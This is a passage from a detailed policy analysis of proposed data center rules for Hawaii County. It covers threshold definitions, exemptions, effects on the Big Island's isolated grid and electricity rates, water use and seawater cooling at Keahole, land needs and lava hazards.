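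The county would also have to decide what to measure. The Utah Legislature's *Data Center Definition (proposed)* (2026) adds the power a center has contracted to buy to the rated capacity of the generators on its site. This prevents a developer from avoiding the threshold by building a private power plant, but it can also count the same demand twice. A center that buys 6 MW and has 6 MW of backup generators would have a capacity of 12 MW under this formula, even if its computers and cooling never used more than 6 MW. On the Big Island, where a company would want plenty of backup power, a 10 MW threshold could apply to a center using about 5 MW.

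Electricity use can also grow after construction. The Birmingham draft counts a project's demand at its "ultimate build-out," so a developer could not get approval for a small first phase and add the rest later. That doesn't fully address existing buildings where new servers use more power than the old ones. The county would need a condition that limits the center's electrical capacity and a way to check that the center complies.

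Floor area is easier to check than power demand. Groton, Connecticut, banned data centers larger than 12,500 square feet, according to AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*. But a rack of AI servers can draw more than ten times as much power as a rack of ordinary ones, so a small building can use a lot of power. A limit on floor area could allow a small AI data center while prohibiting a larger one that serves local businesses and uses less power.

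#### A list of exemptions

Coachella's planning commission recommended a permanent data center ban in July. The draft would still allow small server rooms inside existing businesses, computer systems run by government agencies and schools, and telecommunications facilities that the city code already authorizes elsewhere. It would also allow data processing equipment that supports the main operations of hospitals, public safety agencies and utilities, according to *Coachella Planning Commission Recommends Permanent Data Center Ban, With Two Conditions Attached* (Bluto, 2026).

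A list of exemptions like Coachella's would address much of the worry about vital facilities. It would protect the university and the hospital by name, so neither would depend on an official's idea of typical infrastructure. But a list can easily omit something. Coachella has no reason to consider observatories, and a private observatory's shared data center would not clearly qualify under any of its exemptions. A new Kawaihae building might not qualify either if the county treated it as a standalone data center instead of a telecommunications facility.

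Exempting whole categories can also be too generous. A government agency could build a very large AI center and still be exempt, because the exemption depends on who runs the computers. Even with its list, Coachella's commission asked staff to define more precisely who would be exempt.

Some definitions depend on whom the facility serves. Fairfax County, Virginia, limits its definition to large-scale systems that store and process data for "off-site users," according to the American Planning Association's *Spotlight on Zoning Practice*. This would exclude most hospital server rooms. A cryptocurrency miner could also argue that the definition doesn't cover it, because a miner can run its computers entirely for its own benefit.

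#### Linked buildings

Under Utah's proposed definition, two or more buildings count as one facility if they are under common ownership, operation or control and work as an integrated system. Shared electrical service, cooling, water infrastructure or a private network can be evidence that they are integrated. The buildings can be on different parcels, so a company could not avoid the rule by dividing its land.

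If a landowner sold neighboring lots to twelve unrelated companies, each with a 4 MW data center, the combined load would be 48 MW but no building would reach the threshold. This arrangement is unlikely for one AI developer but plausible for a business park that rents or sells space to many operators. Mercer County's ordinance counts all parts of a development on a parcel together "regardless of ownership," which would help if the land had not yet been divided into lots. The Birmingham draft goes further and adds up demand across buildings and phases, no matter who owns them or when they are built, but officials would still have to decide which buildings belong to the same data center.

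Utah's definition excludes a facility whose computers support a primary business other than handling data. The exclusion makes sense for a hospital, but a bank or an online retailer could claim it for a very large data center of its own. Hawaii County could prevent this by limiting the exclusion to computers on the same site as the business they support.

With that change and a lower threshold, Utah's approach would suit the Big Island better than the July draft. It leaves out facilities used mainly for telecommunications, gives small operators a number to plan around and prevents a single developer from splitting a large project to stay under the threshold. The right threshold depends mainly on how much new demand the island's electrical grid could handle.

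## What a large data center would do to the island's electricity

The Big Island's electrical grid isn't connected to any other. It is run by Hawaii Electric Light, a subsidiary of Hawaiian Electric, the utility that serves most of the state. Hawaii Electric Light has about 91,000 customer accounts, and their combined demand peaked at 183.9 MW in 2025. A 100 MW data center would add more than half that amount.

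A 100 MW data center would add 0.1 percent to the peak load of a mainland region that peaks at 100,000 MW, and a mainland utility that runs short of power can usually import some from its neighbors. On the Big Island, every megawatt has to come from a generator or battery on the island. Each island grid therefore keeps more spare generation than connected mainland utilities and has higher costs, according to Hawaiian Electric Industries' *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report of the utility's parent company. The reserve has to cover the daily peak, maintenance, and the sudden failure of the largest generating unit.

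### The grid today

At the end of 2025 the island had 247.9 MW of firm capacity, generation that the utility can call on at any hour, unlike wind or solar. That was 34.8 percent more than the year's peak load. But 60 MW of it came from Hamakua Energy, an independent plant that burns mostly oil products. Without that plant the island would have had 187.9 MW, 4 MW above the peak.

The island had a shortage of this kind in early 2024. That March, Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *HECO customers on Hawaiʻi Island asked to conserve power this month* (2024) reported that several major units had mechanical problems and that the utility wanted all residents to use less power. The local site Howzit Kohala published the utility's explanation that the island's largest generator, an independently run 60 MW plant, was offline. One Sunday night, in what appears to be the same shortage, a rolling outage cut power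 to 21,557 customers for half an hour each, according to Big Island Now's *Rolling outages likely to continue on Hawai‘i Island due to generation shortfall*.

Big Island Now's *Hawai‘i Island customers urged to continue conserving elctricity to avoid rolling blackouts* reported that conservation, mainly by large businesses and government customers, lowered demand by about 5 MW. A 5 MW data center would have offset that reduction.

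The grid has improved since then. A second large solar plant with batteries, Hale Kuawehi, began commercial operation in March 2025. Together the two plants can deliver 60 MW for four hours when their batteries are full, and the firm capacity figure doesn't include them. But the utility's contract with Hamakua Energy, which provides nearly a quarter of the island's firm capacity, expires at the end of 2030. A data center could open just as the island has to renew that contract or replace the capacity.

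Oil is still the largest source of the island's electricity. The figures below come from Hawaiian Electric's *2025 Renewable Portfolio Standard Status Report* (2026) and include power that customers generate themselves. The oil figure is the total minus renewable sources. A gigawatt-hour (GWh) is a million kilowatt-hours.

| Source | Generation in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | 589 GWh | 42.7% |
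| Customers' own systems, mainly rooftop solar | 261 GWh | 18.9% |
| Geothermal | 208 GWh | 15.1% |
| Wind | 145 GWh | 10.5% |
| Large solar plants | 131 GWh | 9.5% |
| Biofuels | 36 GWh | 2.6% |
| Hydroelectric | 11 GWh | 0.8% |

The utility sold 1,063 GWh to its customers on the island that year. Electricity there is expensive. In February 2026, a household using 500 kilowatt-hours a month paid $228.58, or about 46 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to Hawaiʻi Electric Light's *Hawai‘i Electric Light Energy Cost Recovery Factor for February 2026* (2026). The company has since proposed a rate increase that would add $12 to the typical monthly bill on the island in January 2027 and another $3 a year later, Hawaii Free Press (2026) reported. The state's Public Utilities Commission has to rule on the proposal.

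### Adding a data center

A 20 MW data center running constantly would use about 175 GWh over the 8,760 hours in a year, and a 100 MW center would use about 876 GWh. These estimates assume that each center's size in megawatts includes cooling. The table compares 5 MW, 20 MW and 100 MW centers with the island's 2025 figures.

| | 5 MW center | 20 MW center | 100 MW center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual use | 44 GWh | 175 GWh | 876 GWh |
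| Annual use as a share of 2025 sales | 4% | 16% | 82% |
| Demand as a share of 2025 peak load | 3% | 11% | 54% |
| New peak load | 188.9 MW | 203.9 MW | 283.9 MW |
| Existing firm capacity compared with new peak | 31% above | 22% above | 36 MW short |
| New firm capacity needed for a 30% margin | None | 17 MW | 121 MW |

The last row uses 30 percent because the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that the utility typically maintains that margin. By this measure, the grid could take about 7 MW of new constant demand before it needed another power plant. A threshold of about 5 MW would therefore suit the island much better than the 20 MW in Maine's bill.

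This is only a rough measure. Hawaiʻi Electric Light's *2022 Adequacy of Supply Report* explains the utility's own test, which covers every hour of the year and gives some credit to batteries, wind and solar. Under that test, there might be room for a somewhat larger center, but not for one that uses 100 MW.

#### Where the power would come from

The existing oil plants could supply a 20 MW center in most hours. Powering the center for a year would take about 336,000 barrels of diesel at the fuel efficiency the utility set for its diesel generation in 2026.

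Supplying the center with solar power would require many new panels and batteries. The center would use a third more electricity than the island's two large solar plants produced in 2025, although one of them started partway through the year. It would also need power at night. According to Hawaiian Electric's *Power facts*, the two plants have 240 megawatt-hours of battery storage, enough to run a 20 MW center for 12 hours or a 100 MW center for less than two and a half. The only project in development on the island in February 2026 was 6 MW of shared solar.

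Geothermal power is a better match for a data center because it is available day and night. But a 20 MW center would need 84 percent of the electricity that the island's only geothermal plant, Puna Geothermal Venture, produced in 2025, and existing customers already use that power.

A 100 MW data center would need new firm capacity equal to about half of what the island has now. The developer would in effect pay for a second power system or ask the utility to build one.

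#### Backup

The figure of 17 MW of new capacity for a 20 MW center assumes that the utility has to serve the center even in an emergency. Data centers normally have their own batteries and generators, so a center could agree to disconnect from the grid when power is short. In its *Testimony of the Public Utilities Commission* (2026), for an April hearing, the Hawaii Public Utilities Commission suggested requiring data centers to have enough on-site backup and storage to cut their demand automatically in grid emergencies.

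The island's demand typically peaks on weekdays between 5 and 9 p.m., and an 80 megawatt-hour battery could run a 20 MW center through those four hours. If the utility could rely on the center to disconnect from the grid every time, it would need little or no new capacity for the evening peak, which could greatly reduce the cost. The utility would still need a plan for long shortages like the one in 2024, when supplies were tight for weeks. Running diesel generators for that long takes a lot of fuel and may require a different air permit.

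### What happens when a large load disappears

The power going into a grid must match the power coming out at every moment. American grids run at a frequency of 60 hertz (Hz), which reflects how fast their generators spin. If a large customer suddenly disconnects, the generators briefly produce more power than customers use. The surplus speeds them up, and the frequency rises.

How fast it rises at first depends on the size of the lost load and the energy stored in the spinning machines:

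rate of change = 60 Hz × lost load ÷ (2 × stored energy)

Suppose the island's running generators store 600 megawatt-seconds of energy, a figure chosen only for illustration. If a 20 MW center suddenly disconnected, the grid's frequency would rise by 1 Hz per second until the control systems responded. For a 100 MW center, it would rise by 5 Hz per second, or somewhat more slowly because more generators would be running to supply the larger center. On a mainland grid with a thousand times as much stored energy, losing 100 MW of demand would raise the frequency by only 0.005 Hz per second.

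A fast rise in frequency is dangerous because generators disconnect to avoid damage when it goes too high. Rooftop solar systems can also shut off, and customers on the island have about 155 MW of their own renewable capacity. If too much generation disconnects, the surplus of power becomes a shortage, and the utility's equipment cuts power to neighborhoods to keep the rest of the grid running.

Even when nothing has gone wrong inside a data center, its equipment may switch to batteries if the grid's voltage dips, for example because a tree has fallen on a power line. The center's demand then disappears from the grid just as the utility is dealing with a fault.

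Engineers can reduce the risk by requiring a center to stay connected through short voltage dips and to return gradually after an outage. Batteries can help by absorbing the surplus power. Some of Hawaiian Electric's batteries are "grid-forming," meaning they can help set the grid's voltage and frequency instead of just following them. *GFM Resources on HECO Grids* (Yu, 2026) lists the Kapolei Energy Storage project on Oahu as one. These measures could probably make a 20 MW center manageable. At 100 MW, the center would use close to half of the island's average demand, and the utility would have to design the whole grid around the possibility of the center disconnecting.

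### How other customers could end up paying

Hawaiian Electric passes nearly all of its fuel costs on to customers through an energy charge. In February 2026 the island's energy cost averaged about 18 cents per kilowatt-hour before taxes, but an extra kilowatt-hour from the diesel plants cost about 21.5 cents in fuel alone. If the utility served a 20 MW center with diesel power and averaged the cost across all customers, the energy charge would rise by about half a cent per kilowatt-hour. A household using 500 kilowatt-hours a month would pay nearly $3 more.

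New equipment is a bigger risk because AI companies can change their plans much faster than a utility can pay off a power plant. Suppose the utility spends $100 million on a plant for a data center and plans to recover the money evenly over 20 years. If the data center closes after five years, the utility still has $75 million to collect, or more than $800 for each customer account on the island.

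A large-load tariff is a separate set of rates and contract terms for very big customers. Fukumoto wrote that Maryland and Oregon require utilities to set separate rate schedules so that households don't pay for data center infrastructure, and that Hawaii had no similar policies as of February. A good tariff for the Big Island would make the center pay a minimum amount each month, whether or not it used the power, until the utility had paid off the new equipment. It would also require a deposit or guarantee in case the center's operator went bankrupt.

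Upfront payments work well for equipment that serves one customer, such as a substation. They are harder to calculate for a power plant that supplies the whole island, because the utility and the developer could disagree about how much of the plant the center needs.

A developer could also generate its own power, which would protect other customers if the center stayed off the grid completely. If the center keeps a connection for emergencies, the utility has to hold capacity ready for a customer that rarely buys electricity, and the center should pay for that too. On-site generation can also escape public scrutiny, so the AI Now Institute recommends statewide review of data centers of 20 MW or more, even if they never connect to the grid.

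The Public Utilities Commission would have to approve a large-load tariff. Hawaii County has no power over electric rates, but it can refuse to allow a data center, so zoning is the only strong protection it can offer by itself.

### When a large customer could lower bills

Supporters of data centers argue that a large customer can make electricity cheaper for everyone else. Much of a utility bill pays for things like poles, wires and existing power plants, which cost about the same however much electricity people use. A customer that buys a lot of power day and night takes on a share of those costs.

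A large data center could lower other customers' rates even on the Big Island. Industrial customers on Hawaiian Electric's islands paid an average of 31.3 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2025. If a 20 MW center paid that price, the utility would have about 7 cents per kilowatt-hour left after revenue taxes and diesel fuel, or roughly $12 million a year. Hawaii's regulators set the utility's target revenue independently of how much power it sells, so most of that money would go toward lowering other customers' rates unless the regulators raised the target to pay for new equipment.

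The effect on other customers depends mainly on the cost of new equipment. If the utility's yearly payments of interest and principal equal 10 percent of what it borrows, $12 million a year would finance about $120 million of investment. The 17 MW of new firm capacity could therefore cost up to about $7,000 per kilowatt before other customers started to lose money, leaving aside maintenance and new power lines. A 20 MW center could plausibly avoid causing those losses, especially if it cut its demand during the evening peak.

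The benefit to everyone else depends heavily on the price the data center pays for electricity. Below about 24 cents per kilowatt-hour, its payments would not cover the diesel fuel and taxes for the power it uses. Most data center developers would want to pay far less than that, so a discount large enough to attract one could easily eliminate the benefit.

A data center could also help finance renewable energy. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, makes a version of this argument for Colorado in *Standardize Data Center Development to Benefit Colorado Communities* (2026), provided the state requires data centers to be clean and flexible. The argument has some force in Hawaii because Hawaiian Electric's credit rating fell after the 2023 Maui wildfires. Because the utility buys their power, companies that build solar and wind farms now have more trouble getting cheap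 loans. A technology company with excellent credit could sign a long contract to buy the power instead. A recent state law, Act 266, allows "wheeling," in which a renewable producer sends power to a customer over the utility's lines, but the commission still has to write the rules.

New power supply built for a data center would help the island only if it added to what the utility would have bought anyway. If the data center took the best remaining geothermal or wind site, existing customers might rely on oil-fired power for longer.

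### Renewable energy targets

State law requires 40 percent of Hawaiian Electric's generation to be renewable by 2030 and 100 percent by 2045. The company applies the 2030 target to all of its islands combined, which reached 36.8 percent in 2025. The Big Island alone reached 57.3 percent.

The company's electricity demand grew by 2.5 percent in 2025, the most since 2004. In a company blog post, *Renewable energy up, but customer energy use even higher*, Tangonan (2026) named that growth as one reason the renewable percentage didn't rise further. A 20 MW data center would raise sales on the Big Island by more than six times that rate, all at once.

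If oil supplied all of the new power, a 20 MW center would reduce the island's renewable share from 57 percent to about 51 percent, and a 100 MW center would reduce it to 35 percent. The larger center would also lower the companywide share to 34 percent and roughly double the new renewable power needed to reach 40 percent.

The renewable percentages can also be misleading. If a developer added 876 GWh of new renewable power to the grid for a 100 MW center, the companywide figure would rise to almost 42 percent, past the 2030 target, even though serving existing customers would take as much oil as before. The state's formula leaves out non-renewable power that customers generate on site, so a center could run on its own diesel generators all year without lowering the official percentage. A rule for data centers would need to limit the fuel they burn as well as track the renewable share.

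### The state working group

In House Concurrent Resolution 206, the legislature asked the Hawaii State Energy Office to study these problems, but the request doesn't have the force of law. The resolution is the version of the working group proposal that both chambers adopted. LegiScan's *Hawaii Subject* page on large data centers dates the final adoption to April 27, 2026.

The study covers data centers that need 5 MW or more at any one time. Lawmakers probably added that number because of the Hawaii Public Utilities Commission, whose *Testimony of the Public Utilities Commission* (2026) for a March hearing recommended a clear threshold in megawatts. The commission dropped the suggestion in April, after the House had amended the resolution.

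The text, Hawaii House of Representatives' *Requesting the Hawaii State Energy Office to Convene a Working Group* (2026), asks the group to examine:

- how to make developers pay the full cost of new generation and grid equipment
- how to protect households and small businesses from higher rates
- what data centers should report about their electricity, water and emissions
- how to make sure they run on renewable energy
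- how large loads would affect the reliability of island grids
- the effects of cooling systems on water and the environment

The chief energy officer chairs the group. Its other members include the heads of the utilities commission, the state land board and the economic development department, along with utilities, consumer advocates and environmental organizations.

Lawmakers noted in the resolution that data centers could use 6.7 to 12 percent of US electricity by 2028. One 20 MW center would use about 14 percent of the electricity sold on the Big Island.

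The group's report is due on December 31, 2026, 20 days before the 2027 legislative session opens, and the group itself ends on June 30, 2027. It is unclear how much work it has done. In October, Cozloff described the state as just beginning to study the issue, which leaves little time for a report on rates, reliability and water. Even if the report is on time, it would only lead to proposals, which the legislature or the commission would need months to turn into rules.

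### Would a developer choose the Big Island?

Hawaii has attracted little data center construction so far. The Filipino Chronicle's *Hyperscale AI Data Centers Haven’t Come Ashore Yet* (2026) counted 10 operating data centers in the state, with 27 MW of reported capacity and no new ones planned. Only half of them publish their capacity, so the real total is probably higher. The count of planned projects also seems to leave out AlohaNAP's expansion on Oahu. A single 100 MW center would have nearly four times the capacity reported for the whole state.

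The price of power is the best reason to think a hyperscale developer would stay away. At the 2025 average price for industrial customers, a 100 MW center would pay about $274 million a year for electricity. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is more than many industrial customers on the mainland pay, it would pay $88 million. Prices in Hawaii have risen since then. Outage Pro's *Electricity Rates in Hawaii (May 2026)* (2026), which republishes federal data, put the state's industrial rate at 41.9 cents in May.

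The Big Island has no large block of spare power, so a developer would have to wait for new plants. That wait could deter even the AI companies that might accept expensive power, because a building full of idle chips costs even more. Reliability is another problem. News From The States reported that outages for the average customer in Hawaii have become more frequent over the past decade.

Distance from users would rule out only some uses of a data center on the island. California is roughly 3,900 kilometers away, and light travels through fiber-optic cable at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a signal takes at least 39 milliseconds to get there and back. That delay is too long for some financial trading and a nuisance for some games. It hardly matters for a chatbot that takes several seconds to answer, and it doesn't matter for training an AI model, as long as all the computers are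 in one place.

Geothermal energy is the island's main attraction for data center developers, and some of it is fairly cheap by local standards. In February 2026 the utility paid Puna Geothermal Venture between 7.4 and 17.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, depending on the block of power and the time of day. A project would be much more convincing if a new geothermal plant could supply it at the low end of that range. But the existing plant has a capacity of only 38 MW and already sells to the utility, and its output fell by about a fifth in 2025. A 100 MW center would need new wells and a plant nearly three times as large, and drilling is risky and slow.

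Pacific cables give the Big Island less of an advantage than they seem to, because Google's planned cable would land on Oahu. A company that wanted to be close to it would probably build there, and a center on the Big Island would need a link between the islands.

Officials have seen some interest but no firm plans. In written testimony in April, Mark Glick, the state's chief energy officer, said the potential for data center growth in Hawaii "may be limited" and that his office was still assessing the industry's interest.

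Smaller centers are much more likely, because a telephone company, a government contractor or a group of observatories might need computers on the island and be willing to pay local prices. A hyperscale center would make sense only if a developer found a large new source of cheap power, most likely geothermal, and was prepared to build the power plant too.

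## What a large data center would take in water and land

Opponents of data centers on the Big Island have argued mainly that the island's resources are limited, as Council Member Michelle Galimba did at the July hearing. Big Island Video News noted that communities across the country were objecting to data centers' water and energy use and to their effects on neighborhoods.

Kimball had raised the subject nine months earlier, when the council was reviewing the economy chapter of the county's new general plan. According to Citizen Portal's *County reviews draft economy chapter* (2025), Kimball warned that data centers use a great deal of energy and can require significant water and noise control. That summary is software-generated, so it is weaker evidence than a reporter's account, but the warning is consistent with the bill Kimball later introduced.

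For water, whether Galimba is right depends mostly on the cooling system and on which side of the island the data center is on.

### How cooling uses water

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, which the building has to get rid of day and night.

With evaporative cooling, water carries the heat to a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates. This removes a lot of heat with little electricity. Minerals build up in the remaining water, so operators have to drain some of it regularly.

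With air cooling, fans blow outside air over coils, much as a home air conditioner does. This uses almost no water, but the fans and compressors need more electricity, especially on hot afternoons.

"Closed-loop" cooling recirculates the same liquid past the computers. The term can mislead people because the loop only carries heat out of the building, and releasing that heat may still require water. A cooling tower can evaporate millions of gallons a year, while air-cooled equipment needs very little water after the loop is first filled. A county reviewing a project would need to ask which method the center would use.

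Some data center operators in Hawaii already cool their buildings without evaporating water. Servpac says its MTP Data Center on Oahu uses no water for cooling. According to the industry directory Baxtel, another Oahu facility, East Plaza, will have three air-cooled chillers when it opens in 2027. These buildings are small, but larger centers can use air cooling too.

The drawback of air cooling is that it uses more electricity. If it raised a 20 MW center's demand by 10 percent, the center would need another 2 MW from a grid that has room for only about 7 MW of new constant demand. Some newer AI hardware reduces this problem because it can use coolant as warm as 45°C (113°F). The air on the Kona coast is much cooler than that, so fans could provide most of the cooling without compressors.

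### How much water 20 MW and 100 MW would need

A data center's yearly water use is:

liters per year = computing load in kilowatts × hours in operation × liters per kilowatt-hour

Water use per kilowatt-hour varies enormously. A cooling tower evaporates about 1.5 liters of water to remove one kilowatt-hour of heat, and draining the tower might take another half liter, for a total of 2 liters. Estimates by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory for 2023 work out to a US average of just under 0.4 liters per kilowatt-hour, which is much lower because many centers evaporate little or no water.

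The table treats each center's full size as computing load, which slightly overstates its water use.

| Cooling | 20 MW center | 100 MW center |
|---|---|---|
| Air cooling | Almost none | Almost none |
| Near the US average (0.4 liters per kWh) | 51,000 gallons a day | 254,000 gallons a day |
| Fully evaporative (2 liters per kWh) | 254,000 gallons a day | 1.27 million gallons a day |

The fully evaporative centers would use about 93 million and 463 million gallons of water a year. The Hawaii House of Representatives gave similar ranges in its resolution on the state working group: tens of millions of gallons for medium-sized facilities and hundreds of millions to billions for the largest.

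The fully evaporative 20 MW center would use as much water as about 630 homes, and the 100 MW center as much as about 3,200, based on a common planning figure of 400 gallons a day per home.

The council has already hesitated over a project of roughly that size. Waikōloa Green would put 400 apartments and 300 houses on 700 acres in dry West Hawaii. Greenaway (2026), in *It's The Wild, Wild West For Groundwater Management In Waikōloa*, reported that a council committee focused on water, although the developers had expected questions about wildfire and evacuation. The private water company, which runs eight wells in the area, had given the developers a letter indicating that it would serve the project. The Leeward commission had supported the rezoning 5-0, but it stalled in the committee, according to Big Island Now's *Waikōloa affordable housing projected halted due to infrastructure and evacuation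 concerns* (2026). A data center that needed as much water would be harder to defend because it wouldn't provide housing.

Because the range is so wide, the county couldn't estimate a project's water use from its megawatts alone. The developer would also have to disclose the design, which doesn't always happen. Nolan (2026), in *How Much Water Will The Future Maui Data Center Use?*, reported that federal officials would not give a figure for the 56,000-square-foot military lab and data center under construction in Kihei. They said only that it should not significantly strain the area's infrastructure.

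### Groundwater in West Hawaii

The Keauhou aquifer lies beneath much of the Kona coast. The state water commission has put its sustainable yield, the most that wells can withdraw without damaging the source, at 38 million gallons a day. A 100 MW center cooled entirely by evaporation would take 3.3 percent of that, and a 20 MW one would take 0.7 percent.

Those shares understate the problem because fresh groundwater also flows out along the coast, where it feeds fishponds and anchialine pools (brackish pools connected underground to the sea). A badly placed well can reduce that flow even when total pumping is far below the aquifer's limit. In testimony to the water commission, the group Hui Ola Ka Wai argued that pumping the commission had already approved had harmed protected uses of the aquifer. It also objected to a proposal that relied on a groundwater management plan that did not yet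 exist.

New water is hard to get in Kona, as the experience of a state agency shows. The Natural Energy Laboratory of Hawaii Authority (NELHA) runs an 870-acre technology park at Keahole Point, next to the Kona airport. According to NELHA's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), the agency and its partners have been trying since 2016 to get a permit for an upland well, without success. The park's drinking water allocation dates from the late 1980s and limits it to its 24 existing lots. A data center developer would have no obvious way to get a large new supply faster.

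NELHA is now working with the water commission, Native Hawaiian organizations, developers and environmental groups on the management plan. The Hawai`i Island Economic Development Board (2025), which represents private companies, submitted testimony in October 2025 supporting the commission staff's efforts. NELHA also paid for an offshore survey to look for fresh water beneath the seabed, which might show that the region has more fresh water than people think.

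A data center can use alternatives to drinking water for cooling, such as treated wastewater. Flows at the Kealakehe treatment plant in Kona could rise to around 4 million gallons a day as the county connects more homes to sewers, and a 100 MW center cooled entirely by evaporation would need about a third of that. But the county has very little experience recycling water, and golf courses or farms may want the same supply.

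Desalination is another alternative, and it would take little power. Making a cubic meter of fresh water from seawater takes about 4 kilowatt-hours, so supplying the 20 MW center's 254,000 gallons a day would take about 0.16 MW, compared with the extra 2 MW assumed for air cooling. The developer would still have to build the plant and dispose of the salty waste.

These limits apply mainly to the west side. East Hawaii is far wetter, so water is a much weaker argument against a data center in Hilo.

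### The public trust and Native Hawaiian concerns

Under Hawaii's public trust doctrine, the government holds fresh water for the benefit of the people, and nobody can own it the way they own land. Article XI, section 7 of the state constitution requires the state to protect and regulate water resources. In its 2000 decision on the Waiāhole Ditch, the Hawaii Supreme Court identified purposes the trust protects, including domestic use, natural flows, and Native Hawaiian traditional and customary rights. Private commercial use is not one of these purposes, so a company can get water only if it justifies its use in light of them.

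In a 2014 case about Kauai Springs, a bottling company, the court applied this duty to a county planning commission. The commission had to consider the effect on water before granting permits, and the company had to show that its use would not harm the trust.

That burden could matter to a developer who sought a use permit or a special permit for a data center under Bill 170. For a center in Kona cooled entirely by evaporation, the developer would need evidence about wells, coastal flows and traditional practices. The developer of an air-cooled center would have much less to prove. The existing route for MCX land has no explicit water test, although an opponent could argue in court that the public trust requires one.

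Native Hawaiians who live above West Hawaii's Keauhou aquifer would expect a say in a large data center before its design was finished. In testimony about wells, which did not address data centers, Young, the Big Island representative of Aha Moku, a Native Hawaiian advisory body on natural resources, described about a year of meetings between commission staff and these residents. Young supported the protective measures that came out of the meetings.

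The Office of Hawaiian Affairs' *Testimony in Support of House Bill 969 HD1* (2025) backed a ban on waste facilities near or above significant aquifers, citing the state's constitutional duty. The same reasoning would apply to large fuel tanks on porous lava, though the bill did not concern computing.

Fox, Hester and colleagues (2026) object more directly in a Civil Beat essay, *AI Data Centers Are New Plantations Unless We Build Differently*. They argue that AI can support local livelihoods and culture, but only if island communities have a real say in how companies build and govern it. The comparison with plantations is pointed because sugar companies diverted streams to grow a crop for export, and a data center that used local water to serve customers overseas would look similar to many residents. Fox, Hester and colleagues don't reject all data centers, though, so they might prefer strict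 conditions and local control to a ban like Bill 170.

### Seawater cooling at Keahole

The Big Island has an unusual alternative to fresh water for cooling. The seafloor drops steeply off Keahole Point, and NELHA's pipes bring up cold seawater from as deep as 3,000 feet. The agency converted its laboratory's air conditioning to deep seawater in 1986. CleanTechnica's *District Cooling from the Pacific* (2026) describes the system as a working example that cools a small cluster of buildings, including a business incubator.

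The park distributes more than 20 million gallons of seawater a day, most of it for other uses, such as raising abalone, shellfish and algae.

A 20 MW data center cooled with seawater would need about 7,700 gallons a minute, or 11 million gallons a day, if the water warmed by 10°C (18°F) as it absorbed the heat. A 100 MW center would need about 38,700 gallons a minute. NELHA's *HOST Park Assets* puts the maximum pumping capacity for deep seawater at 43,400 gallons a minute, so the larger center would take about 89% of it.

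The pipes may be a tighter limit than the pumps. In 2012 the company OTI planned a test plant at the park to generate electricity from the temperature difference between deep and surface seawater. Big Island Video News' *OTEC plans for NELHA test platform detailed in draft EA* (2012) reported that OTI could draw no more than 27,000 gallons of deep seawater a minute, and would have to show that the pipe would not fail before going up to 30,000. A 100 MW data center would need considerably more than either limit. But NELHA's permits allow total pumping of more than 130,000 gallons a minute, so a developer could propose new pipes.

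Seawater looks inexpensive for a 20 MW center. NELHA's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) sets a target of less than 0.4 kilowatt-hours per 1,000 gallons pumped. At that rate, pumping the center's whole supply would take less than 0.2 MW. NELHA's *Join Us at HOST Park* lists seawater at about 21 to 80 cents per 1,000 gallons, depending on elevation, plus an energy surcharge. At those prices the center would pay $0.8 million to $3.3 million a year, compared with about $55 million for electricity at the 2025 average industrial price.

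Companies elsewhere have pursued the same idea. Keppel Data Centres was considering a floating data center park in Singapore, according to an article carried by CREtech. The developer forecast that seawater would improve cooling efficiency by up to 80 percent.

NELHA's 2025 report describes 54 projects at the park. None is a data center, and the report doesn't mention a proposal for one. In July, the planning director knew of no application for a data center anywhere on the island.

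A developer would face several obstacles at the park:

- The park reserves its space for energy or ocean-related projects. It has a software developer and a streaming service as tenants, but a large data center would have to argue that its cooling system qualified it.
- The seawater system ran 99.9 percent of the time in 2025. The remaining 0.1 percent is almost nine hours a year, so the center would need a second cooling system.
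- NELHA has a backlog of maintenance, and the ocean is hard on pipes. NELHA's *List of Exemptions* (2025) includes a project to recover sections of two storm-damaged intake pipelines.
- The center would have to dispose of the used seawater. Deep seawater is rich in nutrients, which could feed algae on reefs or in coastal pools if too much of it reached them.

Seawater cooling could remove most of a data center's demand for fresh water and some of its demand for electricity, but the computers would still need 20 MW or 100 MW of power.

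### Land for the building and its power

A few dozen acres would probably be enough for the buildings, cooling equipment and substation of a 100 MW data center. Some mainland sites are far larger. Isthmus' *Madison moves to enact one year moratorium on data center construction* describes a 900-acre Microsoft project in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, which is larger than NELHA's whole park, but Microsoft is building on a much larger scale than 100 MW.

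The power supply could take far more land than the data center itself. A solar farm needs roughly 7 acres per megawatt and produces about a quarter of its maximum output on average. To match a 20 MW center's electricity use over a year, a developer would need about 80 MW of solar panels on 560 acres. A 100 MW center would need 400 MW on 2,800 acres, or more than four square miles, plus batteries. Geothermal wells and oil plants take much less land.

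That area is only about 0.1 percent of the Big Island, so the island has enough land, but it is unclear how much of its industrial land could hold a large data center. NELHA has about 360 acres left for projects, all of it ungraded lava rock. Grading costs around $200,000 an acre, which the agency calls a serious barrier. It would be much less of a barrier for an AI company, since grading a 50-acre site would cost about $10 million, a small part of the cost of a 100 MW data center.

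A developer who couldn't find an industrial site might look to agricultural land, where parcels are larger and a state special permit could override the county's list of uses. Losing a few dozen acres would barely reduce the island's total farmland, but the loss could be significant if the soil was good or the site had irrigation. State law limits solar farms on better soils to 20 acres or 10 percent of a parcel, whichever is less, unless the developer gets a special permit. A 560-acre solar farm would therefore be easiest to place on poor, dry land, which is plentiful in West Hawaii.

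### Lava, earthquakes and wildfire

The US Geological Survey divides the island into nine lava hazard zones, with zone 1 the most dangerous. Zone 1 covers the summits and rift zones of Kīlauea and Mauna Loa, the island's two most active volcanoes. Most of Hualālai, the volcano above Keahole, is in zone 4, and the old Kohala volcano in the north is in zone 9. A developer could therefore avoid the most dangerous areas, but building at Keahole would still carry some risk. A lava flow in 1801 buried Pāʻaiea, a royal fishpond on the same coast.

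More recently, the 2018 Kilauea eruption destroyed some of NELHA's buildings in Puna, and the agency filed claims for $7.6 million. It also shut down Puna Geothermal Venture for more than two years. Eruptions are a serious problem for any plan to run a data center on geothermal power, because the best underground heat is usually near the most dangerous volcanic zones. Even a center in Kohala could lose its power supply to an eruption on the other side of the island.

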